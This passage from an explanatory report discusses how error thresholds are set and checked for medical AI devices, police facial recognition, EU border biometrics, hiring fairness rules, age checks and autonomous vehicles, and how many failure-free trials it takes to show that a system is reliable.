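None of the individual tools tested reached the benchmark, nor did any of the 217 ways of combining their votes or the 156 two-stage arrangements. The best balanced single tool had a sensitivity of 59.4% and a specificity of 59.2%. The tools included three general-purpose language models, all since superseded, so the results do not show what current models can do.

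A more lasting problem is that the benchmark may not suit the task. Retinopathy progresses slowly enough for the next screening to catch a missed case, but a missed message about chest pain may leave no time to correct the error. At the rate of hazards in this study, a tool with exactly 80% on both measures would miss 16.5 hazards in every 1,000 messages and raise about 184 false alarms. Many physicians would probably consider that far too many misses for emergencies. The study's negative conclusion still holds, since a tool that fails a lenient benchmark would also fail a strict one. But if a tool passed, its maker could not use the IDx-DR trial to show that it was safe.

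Basu and colleagues set a second target, better suited to the task, for tools whose alerts a clinician reviews. It required high sensitivity and set no minimum specificity. One simple statistical model met this target with a sensitivity of 85.5%, but it sent 729 of every 1,000 messages to the clinician.

### Where performance goals come from

The missing explanation for IDx-DR's numbers fits a wider pattern. In *Nonconcurrent Control Use in FDA Approval of High-Risk Medical Devices*, Mooghali, Dhruva and colleagues (2025) examined high-risk devices that the FDA approved from 2019 to 2023, including only devices that treat patients, such as heart implants, and not diagnostic or AI devices. For 52 of the 88 devices with a main clinical study, that study compared results at least partly with something other than its own control group.

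Such a comparison can use an "objective performance criterion", a target that researchers derive from earlier trials or registries, ideally by pooling data on individual patients. A performance goal is a similar number with weaker data behind it. Mooghali and colleagues found seven analyses that used objective performance criteria and 63 that used performance goals. For the 63, the FDA's public summaries show the following:

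| Finding | Analyses out of 63 |
|---|---|
| Device met the endpoint | 62 |
| No justification for using a goal instead of a control group | 62 |
| Origin of the goal not stated | 11 |
| Goal previously established by the FDA | 0 |
| Study patients compared with those behind the goal | 3 |

The single justification is not reassuring, because the device was compared with a performance goal after it had failed to meet its main endpoint against a real control group.

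The sample contains only approved devices, and a device that missed its goal would often not have been approved, so the 62 successes are not evidence that the goals were too easy. The lack of explanation for goals is better evidence of a problem. If nobody states where a goal came from, an outsider cannot tell whether it reflects good care, poor care or what the maker expected to achieve. Even the 52 goals with a stated origin, in published literature or earlier trials, may be out of date. Only eight analyses had dated sources, and half of those sources were at least 6.8 years old when the FDA approved the device.

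Only some of this criticism applies to diagnostic AI. In an implant trial without a control group, nobody knows how the patients would have fared without the implant. In the IDx-DR trial, the Wisconsin grading supplied the right answer for each patient, so the researchers could measure sensitivity without a control group. The complaint about unexplained numbers applies to both implants and diagnostic AI.

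### How much testing AI devices report

Few AI devices are known to have had a prospective trial like the one for IDx-DR. Windecker and colleagues examined 903 AI devices, and the public summaries report a clinical performance study for 505 of them (55.9%). The summaries state that the maker did no such study for 218 devices (24.1%) and do not say either way for the remaining 180. Of the 505 studies, the reviewers could identify only 41 as prospective but not randomised, like the IDx-DR trial, and 12 as randomised. Another 193 used existing data, and the summaries do not specify the design of the other 259. Sensitivity figures were available for 183 devices.

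Clinical studies were reported for 30% of recalled devices and 57% of the others. This may not mean that clinical studies prevent recalls, because two thirds of the recalled devices included hardware, compared with a quarter of the rest, and hardware can fail in ways that software cannot.

Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, applied a stricter test to the devices authorised by December 2025. They linked only 34 of the 1,357 devices to a registered clinical trial. Three of those trials had a main endpoint that mattered directly to patients, such as survival or serious illness. The count of 34 is probably too low, because the researchers found trials through links on the FDA's summary pages and would have missed any that weren't linked there. They acknowledge that a lack of published evidence does not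 prove that the FDA's review was poor.

There are few outcome studies partly because the FDA asks most diagnostic makers only for evidence of accuracy. Accuracy is a good substitute for outcomes when doctors already know that finding the disease early helps. Abràmoff and colleagues argue that this is true of diabetic retinopathy but not yet of glaucoma or many other eye diseases. A program could therefore detect a condition very accurately and still do its patients little good.

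### Arguments over fixed goals and equivalence

Sometimes a fixed goal is the only practical option. If a disease is almost always fatal, doctors cannot ethically leave a control group untreated, and a sham implant operation can be hard to justify. Mooghali and colleagues accept goals in such cases, where the course of the disease without the device is predictable. They recommend that the FDA use goals only when a control group is unfeasible or unethical, and that it publish the data behind each goal. These conditions would add little burden, because a manufacturer that has agreed on a goal with the FDA presumably already knows how it was set.

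The main argument for equivalence is speed. Enrolling another 900 patients every time a company redesigns a screen or makes its software faster would be wasteful. A retest on stored images also compares both versions on the same patients, which avoids the patient differences that complicate comparisons between separate trials. Because the FDA has already accepted the earlier device, the maker of a similar one does not have to establish again how many errors are tolerable.

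That last advantage depends on how well the earlier device was tested. Abulibdeh and colleagues object that gaps in evidence carry over along a chain of equivalent devices, so a product can reach the market through a series of predecessors that nobody tested thoroughly. Windecker and colleagues add that a manufacturer may even claim equivalence to a device that has been voluntarily recalled. The retinal programs are a favourable case because their chain starts with a careful trial. For the many devices with no reported clinical study, "equivalent" may mean little more than similar in design and purpose.

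A regulator could also base the threshold on human performance. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a program that clears X-rays on its own in Britain should at least meet the professional standards for people who report them. British law currently requires a human to sign off each report, and no agreed safety threshold exists. In the studies the paper cites, programs set up for this task reached sensitivities above 99%, but with specificities between 28% and 67%. Their developers evidently considered a missed abnormality much worse than a false alarm, so a goal of 85% copied from retinal screening would not have been useful to them.

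Mooghali and colleagues want the FDA, manufacturers, doctors and patients to develop objective performance criteria together, particularly for types of device that have been on sale for years. Retinal screening seems ready for this, because the trials of IDx-DR, AEYE-DS and EyeArt all used the same scale to grade the disease. EyeArt's trial had 655 participants, and Innolitics lists the program's sensitivity for more than mild disease as 92.9% to 100%, depending on the group of patients. The FDA could pool the data from the three trials, publish a minimum standard for the whole class and explain how it was derived, although the choice of level would still be a value judgement.

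## Thresholds for decisions about people: error costs and differences between groups

A program that ranks job applicants or matches faces harms people mainly by making wrong decisions about them. Standard setters have no accident record from which to derive a threshold, so they have to start with how bad each kind of mistake is.

### From error costs to a cut-off

Suppose a program gives each case a calibrated score, meaning that of all the cases scored 0.2, about 20% really are what the program is looking for. Acting on a case with score p is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP, where C_FP is the cost of a false alarm (a false positive). Leaving the case alone has an expected cost of p × C_FN, where C_FN is the cost of a miss (a false negative). Acting is cheaper when p × C_FN is greater than (1 − p) × C_FP, which is the same as saying that p is greater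 than

t = C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If a miss costs nine times as much as a false alarm, the threshold t is 1/(1 + 9) = 0.1, and the user should act on every score above it. Of ten cases scored 0.1, on average one is true and nine are not. Acting on all ten therefore produces nine false alarms at a cost of 1 each, while acting on none produces one miss at a cost of 9, so the expected cost is the same. When both mistakes cost the same, the threshold is 0.5.

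The ratio C_FN/C_FP is the factor U from the melanoma example, so Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues' moral objection to U applies here too. A U of 333 would mean acting on any mole with more than a 0.3% chance of being malignant.

The formula gives an operating point but does not show whether the program is good enough to use, because even a program that hardly separates good cases from bad ones has a best cut-off. The formula also fails if the score is not a probability. Face recognition programs, for example, produce a similarity score, and a similarity of 0.6 does not mean a 60% chance that two pictures show the same person.

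### Whose costs count

An employer and an applicant can lose different amounts from the same mistake. Suppose a program estimates the risk that an applicant would do the job badly. An employer with plenty of applicants loses little by rejecting a good one, so suppose it loses one unit from that mistake and three from a bad hire. It should then reject everyone whose risk is above 1/(1 + 3) = 0.25. If the applicant's own loss adds two units to the loss from a wrongful rejection, the threshold rises to 3/(3 + 3) = 0.5. Applicants with a risk between 25% and 50% are then no longer rejected, although the program and its scores are unchanged.

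British police chiefs faced a choice of this kind in 2024. Investigators can compare a picture of a suspect with more than 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), Britain's measurement institute, found that wrong matches were more likely for women, Black people and people aged 40 and under. The National Police Chiefs' Council raised the match threshold enough to greatly reduce the difference, but reversed the decision a month later because forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. The share of searches that produced a possible match had fallen from 56% to 14%. At about 25,000 searches a month, the figure given in the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the NPL tests, that is a fall from about 14,000 to 3,500 a month.

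False positive rates differed greatly between groups at some settings. Quinn's *ICO Demands "Urgent Clarity" on Police Facial Recognition Bias* gives rates of 5.5% for Black people, 4.0% for Asian people and 0.04% for white people. According to a news report reposted by the AI Incident Database, analysts measured these rates at a lower setting. The Home Office and the police chiefs refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which setting is in use, so outsiders cannot tell how far the figures apply.

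The forces had a case for the lower cut-off, since a trained operator and then an investigating officer check every possible match, and by November 2025 no force had reported a wrongful arrest from these searches. Missed matches also harm crime victims, not just the police. But the fall from 56% to 14% measures possible matches, not correct ones, so it does not show how many useful leads the higher cut-off removed. And the forces that gain the leads took part in the decision, while the people whom the lower cut-off exposes to suspicion did not.

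The government now plans to take some of this decision away from police forces. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) promises a legal code of practice, independent testing for bias, and a watchdog that could ask a court to stop a force from using the technology. It does not specify a maximum error rate. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) adds that the watchdog will have powers to "enforce standards", but these standards still have to be written.

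### Explicit limits at the EU border

EU law sets numerical limits on errors in the Entry/Exit System, which registers short-stay visitors from outside the EU. *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2019/329* fixes a false positive rate and limits the false negatives allowed when the system operates at that rate.

| Check | False positive rate | False negative rate must be below |
|---|---|---|
| One traveller against one record, by face | 0.05% | 1% |
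| One traveller against one record, by fingerprint | 0.05% | 0.5% |
| One traveller against the whole database, by fingerprint | 0.1% | 1.5% |
| One traveller against the whole database, by face and fingerprint | 0.1% | 1% |

In the first row, the operator must set the cut-off so that 5 in 10,000 impostors pass as someone else. The system meets the standard if, at that cut-off, it wrongly rejects fewer than 100 in 10,000 genuine travellers. The Commission has fixed both the operating point and the acceptance threshold, whereas the AI Act leaves both to the provider.

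Searching a whole database needs its own limit because every record is another chance of a false match. At a false match rate of 0.05% per comparison, a search of a million records would return 500 wrong people on average. To keep false positives to 0.1% of searches, the rate per comparison has to be around one in a billion.

The Commission does not explain in the decision how it chose these values. It also applies them to all travellers together, so the system could meet every limit while rejecting one group far more often than another.

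The regulation underlying the decision defines the false positive identification rate as the proportion of "returned matches" that belong to someone other than the traveller. To measure it, however, the Commission has the operator remove the traveller's own record, search the rest, and count any match as false. Every match in this test is false by design, so the test can only measure how often a search for someone who is not in the database returns a match. The proportion defined in the regulation is a different quantity, and in practice it can be hundreds of times larger.

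### When most alerts are wrong

In live facial recognition, police scan a crowd with cameras and compare each face with a watchlist of people they are looking for. The College of Policing's *Key performance metrics* (2022) advises that the false alert rate, the share of passers-by who trigger a false alert, should be 0.1% or less "in most scenarios".

Suppose 100,000 people walk past, 20 of them are on the watchlist, and the system recognises 18 of those. At a false alert rate of 0.1%, the other 99,980 people trigger about 100 false alerts. Only 18 of the 118 alerts, or about 15%, are correct, even though the system wrongly flags just one passer-by in a thousand. The share of alerts that are correct depends on both the false alert rate and the base rate, the fraction of the crowd on the watchlist.

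| On the watchlist, per 100,000 passers-by | False alert rate | Correct alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.1% | 18 | 100 | 15% |
| 2 | 0.1% | 1.8 | 100 | 2% |
| 200 | 0.1% | 180 | 100 | 64% |
| 20 | 0.017% | 18 | 17 | 51% |
| 20 | 0.0003% | 18 | 0.3 | 98% |

In the first row, stopping everyone the system flags is worthwhile only if missing a wanted person is more than 5.6 times as bad as stopping an innocent one. In the second row, missing a wanted person must be more than about 56 times as bad. The same cut-off can therefore be reasonable outside a stadium where police expect several suspects but unreasonable on an ordinary shopping street.

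British Transport Police scanned more than 330,000 faces at London railway stations and got one false alert and no correct ones, a false alert rate of about 0.0003%, according to Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026). In the first four deployments listed in the Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026), the cameras saw about 61,000 faces, and the force counted 33 correct alerts and no false ones. The base-rate objection is serious at the College's 0.1% but weak at the rates the Metropolitan Police reports. Neither record includes wanted people the cameras missed, because police can measure that only by sending known volunteers through the crowd.

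### How British police chose their settings

The College bases its 0.1% figure on "operational experience to date" and lets a senior officer in each force decide what level is acceptable. But Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition* (2026) describes the same figure as a "national requirement".

The best public evidence on threshold settings is Mansfield's *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (2023), a National Physical Laboratory test of the facial recognition software that the Metropolitan and South Wales police used. In the summer of 2022, 405 volunteers walked past police cameras in London and Cardiff about 4,000 times in total. To get enough errors to analyse, Mansfield replayed the video against a watchlist of 178,000 custody photographs, far larger than any real watchlist.

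| Cut-off | Volunteers on the list recognised | False alert rate | Asian, Black and white volunteers falsely matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.56 | 94% | 1.15% | 8, 22 and 3 |
| 0.58 | 88% | 0.48% | 4, 11 and 0 |
| 0.60 | 85% | 0.25% | 2, 4 and 0 |
| 0.62 | 82% | 0.05% | 0, 1 and 0 |
| 0.64 | 79% | 0% | none |

With a more typical list of 10,000 faces, the false alert rates would be about 18 times lower. Mansfield recommended a cut-off of at least 0.60, and the Metropolitan Police's January 2026 deployments used at least 0.64. On these figures, if the force raised the cut-off from 0.60 to 0.64, it would miss six of every 100 wanted people it would otherwise recognise.

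Mansfield counted a setting as "equitable" if groups did not differ, if any difference was not statistically significant, or if it was too small to matter in practice. A smaller test makes the significance criterion easier to meet. At 0.60, with slightly looser rules for detecting faces, the program falsely matched seven volunteers, none of them white, although white volunteers made 45% of the passes. If false matches occurred at random, that would happen about 1.5% of the time (0.55^7). Choosing this comparison after seeing the result exaggerates its weight, but seven cases are still weak evidence of equal treatment, particularly as the imbalance at 0.56 was clear. Similarly, the program recognised 83% of Black women on the list and 90% of everyone else, a difference that narrowly counted as not significant because its p-value was 0.051, just above the conventional cutoff of 0.05.

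The practical criterion gives better support for a threshold of 0.60, because the risk of a false alert is small for both Black and white men, though unequal. With a list of 10,000, Mansfield estimated that a Black man would trigger a false alert about once in 4,300 passes and a white man less than once in 10,000.

The same question came up again with real crowds. BBC News' *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* reports that the Metropolitan Police scanned more than three million faces in a year and had ten false alerts, eight of which involved Black people. The force called the imbalance "not statistically significant". That would be true only if close to half of the people scanned were Black, and the 2021 census put the Black share of London's population at about 13.5%. The make-up of the watchlist may explain part of the imbalance, since it affects who gets falsely matched,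 but the harm to the person stopped is the same. The force has a stronger argument in the low total, which the Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition* gives as 12 false alerts in a year.

Essex Police uses a different program, Corsight's Apollo 4, which has its own scoring scale. The force paused deployments after a Cambridge University study found that the program recognised Black men on the watchlist significantly more often than other groups. In a separate study, NPL found a disparity in the same direction but did not consider it significant. Essex settled on a cut-off of 55. According to Science & Technology in Policing's *Fairness and Accuracy of Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition Algorithm*, differences between groups were not significant at 55 or 63. The summary does not report the same for 50, which NPL also examined.

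The police's chief scientific adviser had told the force that it could lower the threshold to 51, but that a 1.7% gain in identifications was not necessarily worth 0.23% more false alarms. If these figures are percentage points, and 20 of 100,000 passers-by are on the watchlist, the lower threshold would find 0.34 more wanted people and produce 230 more false alerts, or nearly 700 for each extra identification. With a watchlist a tenth as long as the one used to measure the 0.23%, there would be nearly 70 for each extra identification. The advice therefore implies a limit on how many false alerts an identification is worth, though Essex Police never states one.

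### The four-fifths rule

American hiring law had a numerical test for differences between groups before any of these programs existed. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the US Supreme Court held that a job test can be unlawful if it disproportionately excludes one race and is not related to the job, even if the employer meant no harm. Lawyers call this disparate impact. Agencies then had to decide how large a difference deserved attention. A committee advising California's Fair Employment Practice Commission proposed 80%, and the state published the figure in its 1972 guidelines on employee selection.

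Four federal bodies adopted the four-fifths rule in the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures of 1978. They generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate. An employer whose test produces such a gap has not automatically broken the law, but it has to show that the test is related to the job. The rule identifies tests that need scrutiny and does not measure whether they pick good workers.

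An employer can fail the four-fifths rule by chance alone. If ten men and ten women apply and the employer selects five men and three women, the women's selection rate is 60% of the men's. One more woman would have brought it to exactly 80%. Even if every applicant has the same 50% chance of selection, one sex's rate will fall below four-fifths of the other's in about 56% of hiring rounds of this size.

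A large employer can pass despite a clear gap. Suppose 10,000 men and 10,000 women apply, and a program selects 50% of the men and 42% of the women. The ratio is 84%, which passes, but the program selects 800 fewer women than men. The gap is more than eleven standard errors wide, so chance is not a credible explanation. The guidelines let agencies disregard a larger difference that rests on small numbers, and act on a smaller one that is significant "in both statistical and practical terms".

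The ratio also depends on which outcome is counted. In the Police National Database figures, 94.5% of Black people and 99.96% of white people were not falsely matched, a ratio of about 95%, yet Black people were falsely matched about 137 times as often. A four-fifths test on the favourable outcome can hardly detect a disparity when the harm is rare.

Federal agencies have largely stopped using the four-fifths rule to bring cases. In April 2025 President Trump ordered them, in Executive Order 14281, to give disparate-impact enforcement the lowest priority. That September the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces the hiring law, instructed its staff to close complaints based on disparate impact alone. Neither step repealed the guidelines or the statute, which Congress amended in 1991 to include disparate impact. Rejected applicants can still sue, and the four-fifths figure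 is still used in private lawsuits. In practice, it is also used as a benchmark for the selection ratios that New York City requires employers to publish for automated hiring tools.

### Equal error rates or equal predictive value

Unlike selection rates, two other common measures of fairness take into account whether decisions were right. Equal error rates mean that the program wrongly flags, and wrongly misses, the same share of people in each group. Equal predictive value means that a flag is correct equally often in each group. When base rates differ between groups, a program that makes mistakes generally cannot meet both requirements.

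Suppose a bank's program flags borrowers who are likely to default. Each group has 1,000 borrowers, and the program flags 80% of those who would default and 20% of those who would repay.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would default | 500 | 200 |
| Defaulters flagged | 400 | 160 |
| Reliable borrowers flagged | 100 | 160 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 80% | 50% |

The error rates are identical, but a flag is much less trustworthy in group B, for the same reason that most alerts in a crowd can be wrong. To raise B's figure to 80% while still catching 160 defaulters, the program could wrongly flag only 40 of the 800 reliable borrowers. B's false positive rate would then be 5% against A's 20%. In general, if the program catches a share s of true cases, wrongly flags a share f of the others, and the base rate is b, then

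share of flags that are correct = s × b / (s × b + f × (1 − b))

If a system has the same sensitivity and false positive rate for two groups but their base rates differ, the share of flagged people who are correctly flagged will also differ, unless the false positive rate is zero. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, and separately the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova, proved versions of this result in 2016. They were responding to a dispute over COMPAS, a program that American courts use to predict reoffending. ProPublica had found that it wrongly labelled Black defendants high-risk about twice as often as white defendants, and its maker replied that the label was about equally reliable for both groups.

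When base rates differ between groups, a single cost-based cut-off on a calibrated score will usually produce unequal error rates. Separate cut-offs could equalise them, but a bank would then lend to one person and refuse another with the same risk. In American hiring, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids different cut-offs by race or sex on employment tests. Elsewhere, the choice depends on how much weight to give equal error rates, which matter to reliable borrowers who might be wrongly refused, and how much to give equal predictive value, which ensures that a flag implies the same risk in every group. These comparisons are also only as accurate as the recorded base rates. If the records count arrests, and police arrest one group more readily for the same conduct, part of the difference in base rates is an error that equal predictive value would preserve.

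### Age checks without a number

Regulators sometimes choose not to set a numerical threshold. Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 requires services that allow pornography to use age checks that are "highly effective" at determining whether a user is a child. In January 2025 Ofcom, the communications regulator, published guidance that requires a method to be technically accurate in tests, robust in real conditions, reliable, meaning that its results are reproducible and based on trustworthy evidence, and fair across groups. Ofcom also lists methods that can qualify, including photo-ID matching and estimating age from a face, and rules out simply asking users whether they are 18.

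Ofcom decided against setting a numerical threshold, such as 99% accuracy, for the time being. It said numerical thresholds might complement the criteria later, once testing methods, industry standards and independent research had developed further. It also wanted to leave room for new methods.

An accuracy figure for age checks means little without the ages of the people tested. Suppose a program's estimates scatter around the true age with a standard deviation of three years (an invented figure). With a cut-off of 18, it would almost never reject a 40-year-old but would admit 37% of 17-year-olds, so its maker could reach 99% accuracy by testing mostly older adults. Raising the cut-off to 25 would admit only 0.4% of 17-year-olds but would reject 84% of 22-year-olds. That may be acceptable if rejected adults can show an identity document instead, which takes a minute or two, but it is much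 less acceptable for adults who have no document.

These difficulties are more a reason to specify the number better, for example as a maximum share of 17-year-olds admitted, than a reason to have no number. Until Ofcom sets one, a website has to judge for itself whether its check is "highly effective", and it learns whether Ofcom agrees only if Ofcom investigates.

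## Verifying a threshold by statistical testing

The most direct way to check whether a system meets its threshold is to run it on many cases and count the failures. This works well when the threshold allows frequent errors. The IDx-DR trial could rule out a sensitivity below 75% with only 198 cases of disease, because a program that misses one case in four would be expected to miss about 50 of them. With a limit such as one failure in ten million hours, a test will probably end without any failure, and the tester has to work out how much that proves.

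### Counting trials without a failure

Suppose a system fails with probability p at each decision, independently of its other decisions. It gets through n decisions without failing with probability (1 − p)^n. To claim that the failure rate is below p, the tester chooses n so that a system with a rate of exactly p would have only a small chance, α, of getting through. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to α gives

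n = ln(α) / ln(1 − p)

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p. For 95% confidence, α is 0.05 and ln α is about −3, so n is roughly 3/p. For 99% confidence, n is about 4.6/p.

| Limit to be shown, at 95% confidence | Needed without a failure | Needed with one failure | Time for one unit without a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^-3 per decision | 2,995 decisions | about 4,740 decisions | depends on the pace |
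| 10^-7 per hour | 30 million hours | 47 million hours | 3,400 years |
| 10^-9 per hour | 3 billion hours | 4.7 billion hours | 340,000 years |

The second limit is the same size as the EU's indicative figure for driverless vehicles, and the third is the same size as aviation's limit for a catastrophic failure. A larger fleet shortens the testing time. A thousand vehicles running day and night would complete 30 million hours in 3.4 years, but 10,000 aircraft flying day and night would still need 34 years to complete 3 billion hours.

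A 95% confidence level means that a system at the limit would have at most a 5% chance of passing the test, not that this particular system has a 95% probability of meeting the limit.

If the system fails once during the test, the tester needs more trials to show that its failure rate is within the limit, p. There must be enough trials that a system with failure rate p would have at most a 5% chance of failing once or not at all, which takes about 4.7/p trials. If the system fails twice, the tester needs about 6.3/p.

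The tester should decide before starting how many failures to allow. A test that allows none often rejects good systems: one with a true failure rate of a tenth of the limit p still has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 3/p trials. Allowing one failure in 4.7/p trials reduces the chance of rejecting that system to 8%. But if the tester plans to allow none and extends the test only after seeing a failure, a system exactly at the limit gets two chances to pass, which raises its total chance of passing from 5% to 7.6%.

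### Failures too rare to test for

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli illustrated the problem with a flight program that is allowed a 10^-9 probability of failure during a ten-hour flight. Such a program would run for ten billion hours on average before failing, so engineers testing 10,000 copies at once would wait 114 years on average for the first failure.

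Running tests faster than real time helps only if the system receives inputs rarely. Flight control software handles ten or more inputs a second, and a test cannot supply them much faster. In Butler and Finelli's calculation, a system that receives one input a month would need only 16 days of testing if each test took a tenth of a second. A program that reads stored X-rays can also work through them quickly, but someone has to establish the right answer for every image.

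Engineers have also tried to predict a program's eventual failure rate by fixing each fault as it appears and extrapolating the decline. Butler and Finelli applied this method to a program that failed on 98% of inputs after the first fix and on 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, 23 fixes would be enough to meet the flight limit, but the 23rd fault would cause failures so rarely that testers would need about 340,000 years on average to find it. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) reports the same diminishing returns in a command and control system, where nearly twelve times as much testing made the expected time to the next failure less than four times as long. Returns diminish because testers find the faults that cause frequent failures early, so later fixes reduce the failure rate less.

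Littlewood and Strigini also offer a rule of thumb that someone who knows only that a program has run for t hours without failing should give it an even chance of running for another t hours without failing. That person would need to observe a billion hours of failure-free operation before giving the program even odds of completing another billion.

Redundancy can lower a system's failure rate, but verifying the lower rate by testing remains difficult. If three programs vote, and each fails independently once in a million executions, two or more fail together about three times in a trillion. Three million runs could confirm each program's own rate, but confirming independence is much harder because joint failures would be too rare to observe in a practical amount of testing. In an experiment that Butler and Finelli describe, John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 separately written versions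 of one program on a million inputs, and joint failures were far more common than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini attribute this partly to some inputs being harder than others, so that a failure in one version makes a failure in another more likely. Two networks trained on similar photographs may fail on the same images for the same reason.

Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, say that the limit on what testing can show depends on the system and on how much testing its makers can afford. They reject the fixed limit, such as a failure probability of 10^-4, that other writers have attributed to them. Cheap computing has made far longer tests possible, so the main doubt may be whether the test equipment and the procedure that judges each answer can be trusted.

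### The miles needed for road deaths

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, contains the best-known calculation of this kind for cars. It starts from the 2013 American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that automated vehicles do no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving non-stop at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

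Showing that a fleet is safer than human drivers takes much more driving. If automated vehicles caused 20% fewer deaths, a test would need about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of demonstrating any improvement at 95% confidence. This estimate assumes that the human rate is known exactly and stays constant, but that rate fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers cannot "drive their way to safety" before release. Waymo had driven 271.3 million driverless miles by June 2026, close to Kalra and Paddock's lower figure of 275 million, so the distance is no longer out of reach. But Waymo drove those miles in service, with many versions of its software, so they could not have informed the decision to release the first version. The lower figure also assumes no deaths, and one death would raise it to about 435 million miles.

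### Starting from earlier evidence

The formula n = ln(α)/ln(1 − p) does not account for what engineers knew before the test. In Bayesian inference, an assessor uses that knowledge to assign probabilities to different failure rates, then updates them with the test results. However, few assessors could defend a complete set of such probabilities, and when a test produces no failures, the starting probabilities can largely determine the result.

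Conservative Bayesian inference asks for less. The assessor states only a few beliefs that the evidence supports, and the method searches all the probability distributions consistent with them for the one that leads to the least favourable conclusion. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, applied it to RAND's problem. Their assessor is 90% confident, before any road test, that a vehicle is at least 100 times safer than human drivers. In the worst case consistent with this belief, there is a 90% chance that the vehicle is exactly 100 times safer and a 10% chance that it is just barely worse than a human. After n miles without a death, the odds that the vehicle is safe enough are

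(0.9 / 0.1) × e^((p − ε) × n)

Here p is the death rate for human drivers, 1.09 × 10^-8 per mile, and ε is one hundredth of p. For 95% confidence, the odds must reach 19 to 1, which takes 69 million miles of driving, a quarter of RAND's figure.

The reduction in required miles comes entirely from the assessor's starting confidence. An assessor who starts with 10% confidence needs 476 million miles. By the same formula, one who starts with about 49% needs RAND's 275 million, and one who starts with 95% needs no test. The method therefore adds the assumption that the starting confidence is justified.

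A record of earlier successes is one possible basis for confidence in a new vehicle. By a formula in Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 paper, someone who knows only that a development method has succeeded in all n attempts should expect the next to succeed with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). Eight successes give 90%. But testers would have needed to drive each of those eight earlier vehicles about 27 billion miles without a death to establish that it was 100 times safer than a human driver. Zhao and colleagues would rather base confidence on simple safety subsystems, such as one that brings the vehicle to a safe stop. Engineers can verify these by conventional means because they contain no learned component. This basis is reasonable if the danger is a crash of the main computer, but weaker if the danger is that the vehicle fails to recognise a pedestrian, since a simple backup may not recognise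 the pedestrian either.

A single death raises the required distance from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion, given the same 90% starting confidence and an assumed floor of 10^-15 deaths per mile that no vehicle can beat. The increase is large because, in the new worst case, a good vehicle is so close to perfect that a death is strong evidence that the vehicle is bad.

The records must also include the type of each failure. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a monitor that decides whether to override a vehicle's planned manoeuvre. The monitor can fail by intervening needlessly or by not intervening when it should. An assessor who knows only that one failure occurred can regain 95% confidence after enough further decisions without a failure. An assessor who knows that the failure was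 a needless intervention may never regain it, because the assessor's stated beliefs may allow for a good monitor that never makes this mistake. Recording less detail thus makes the system look better, even though the method is designed to be cautious. The problem becomes manageable if the assessor can justify a minimum rate for each type of failure.

### Counting more frequent events

Crashes and injuries are far more common than deaths, so testers can measure them sooner. Kalra and Paddock calculated that 3.9 million miles without a reported injury would show that a fleet matches the human injury rate, and that 1.6 million miles without a reported crash would show that it matches the human crash rate.

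To draw a conclusion about deaths from crash data, the tester has to assume that automated vehicles have the same ratio of deaths to crashes as human drivers. In RAND's figures, human drivers have about 174 reported crashes for each death. If an automated fleet had a third as many crashes, but each was four times as likely to kill, the fleet would appear three times as safe by crash rate but cause a third more deaths than human drivers.

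Some developers count disengagements, the occasions when a safety driver takes over or the vehicle hands back control. Zhao and colleagues consider the trend in disengagements useful for planning a test programme but unsuitable as a basis for safety claims.

### Stopping early

In a sequential test, the tester checks the results as they come in and stops once they are clear enough. The tester has to fix the stopping rules in advance. If a maker could keep extending a test and recalculating an ordinary 95% confidence limit, even a system exactly at the threshold would eventually pass.

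The classic design is Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test. Suppose the limit is one failure in 1,000 decisions, and the tester wants to pass systems that fail only once in 10,000. The tester accepts a risk of about 5% of passing a system that fails at the limit, and the same risk of rejecting one that fails at the lower rate. After each decision, the tester compares how well the two failure rates explain the results so far. The system passes after 3,270 decisions without a failure, and each failure adds about 2,560 to that number. The tester rejects the system if a second failure comes within roughly the first 1,850 decisions.

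Most of the reduction in testing comes from bad systems, which fail early. A good system must still be tested on about 3/p decisions, because with fewer, a system whose error rate is exactly at the limit p would have more than a 5% chance of passing.

A sequential test also assumes that the failure rate stays the same from the first trial to the last. Makers are tempted to fix the fault after a failure and restart the count, which breaks this assumption. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) describes a stricter rule that Bev Littlewood and David Wright published in 1997. Under this rule, the assessor keeps the failure in the record and assumes that the fix changed nothing.

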